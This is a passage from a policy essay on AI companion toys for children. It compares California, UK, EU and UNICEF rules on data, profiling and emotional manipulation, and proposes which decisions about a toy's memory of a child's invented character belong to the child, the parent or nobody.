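The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the ban is too broad and denies children technology that could benefit them. A toy that met every standard in Adam's Law would still be illegal to sell. Supporters can reply that parents can't currently tell which toys are safe. The Cambridge researchers also had trouble telling, and found many makers' privacy practices unclear or missing important details.

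### Europe, the UK and UNICEF

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the UK's version of it give Bea herself the right to have her personal data erased, whatever her age. But a five-year-old can't write to a company, so a parent would normally use the right for her, and Bea's parent wants the data kept. The right also has exceptions, and the maker decides how easy it is to use.

The UK's data protection regulator applies the children's code to online services that children are likely to use, including connected toys. Under the code, companies must turn profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to leave it on, taking account of the child's best interests. The code allows for profiling that the core service depends on, and makers of toys like Biscuit will say that their toys need it to work. Companies must not use children's data in ways that harm their wellbeing,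 or nudge them into giving up privacy. If a parent can monitor a child, the child must get an obvious sign when this is happening. For children too young to read, the code suggests a button or spoken prompt that sends them to an adult for help. That is sensible for most problems, but it would send Bea back to her father.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This might cover a toy that frightened children into continuing to play, but probably not one that said "I missed you". The act also bans most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, but not at home. It sets no general limit on how long a toy can store information about a child, leaving that to data protection law.

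From August 2030, new EU toy safety rules will require makers to assess a digital toy's risks to children's mental health as well as its physical dangers. The rules set no limit on how affectionately a toy can talk or how much it can remember, so much will depend on how makers and regulators judge those risks.

UNICEF's advice is broader than any of these laws, but it isn't binding. UNRIC's *Guidance on AI and children* lists the ten requirements in UNICEF's guidance, now in its third edition, which include supporting children's best interests and being transparent with children themselves. The new edition adds material on AI companions. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) introduces a June policy brief and a set of recommendations for companies, which UNICEF warns them not to treat as a checklist for complying with national laws. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* argues that parental controls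 are necessary, but that a company relying on them alone treats children as an afterthought. On these principles, somebody should explain to Bea what will happen to Pip, but the company and the law must still settle how long the company may keep him.

### Dividing the decisions

Adam's Law separates settings that a parent can change from behaviour that nobody can permit. But neither it nor the other laws give a five-year-old anything that she controls by herself in practice. She should have the final say on choices where a mistake would do little harm and she can reverse it by speaking.

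| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the toy, refusing a topic, dropping a character or bringing one back | The child alone | It is her play, and she can change her mind |
| Telling the toy not to mention something she said earlier | The child alone, except for safety information such as allergies | She may be embarrassed, and the toy loses little |
| Turning on memory between sessions, and choosing how long it lasts | A parent | The child can't judge the risk of a leak |
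| Permanently deleting the child's stories, or saving a copy | A parent, after asking the child | Deletion can't be undone, and a parent may have motives of his own |
| Setting time limits and the range of topics | A parent | These concern the child's needs as well as her preferences |
| Letting the toy claim to love, miss or need the child | Nobody | She can't easily see through it, and it can keep her playing |
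| Advertising to the child or selling her data | Nobody | It serves the company at her expense |
| Monitoring the child without her knowledge | Nobody | She can't decide what to confide if she doesn't know who is listening |
| Keeping records with no end date | Nobody | The adult she becomes never agreed to it |

Some parents will object to the ban on hidden monitoring, because a child who knows her father can listen may not mention what he most needs to hear. A narrow exception for danger addresses much of this objection. Under Adam's Law, a company that sees a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can notify a parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm. The company has to tell the child that it is notifying the parent.

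For Pip, the division gives Bea and her father most of what they want. Biscuit immediately stops mentioning Pip and truthfully tells Bea, "I won't talk about Pip. I'll ask Dad about the stories." The company waits a week in case she changes her mind, as she did about the drawing. If she still wants Pip gone, her father can save the 14 stories, without the transcripts, and the company deletes everything else it holds about Pip. Her father should tell her that he has the stories. If she is cross about that, it is for the two of them to sort out, as it would be if he had rescued her drawing from the bin.
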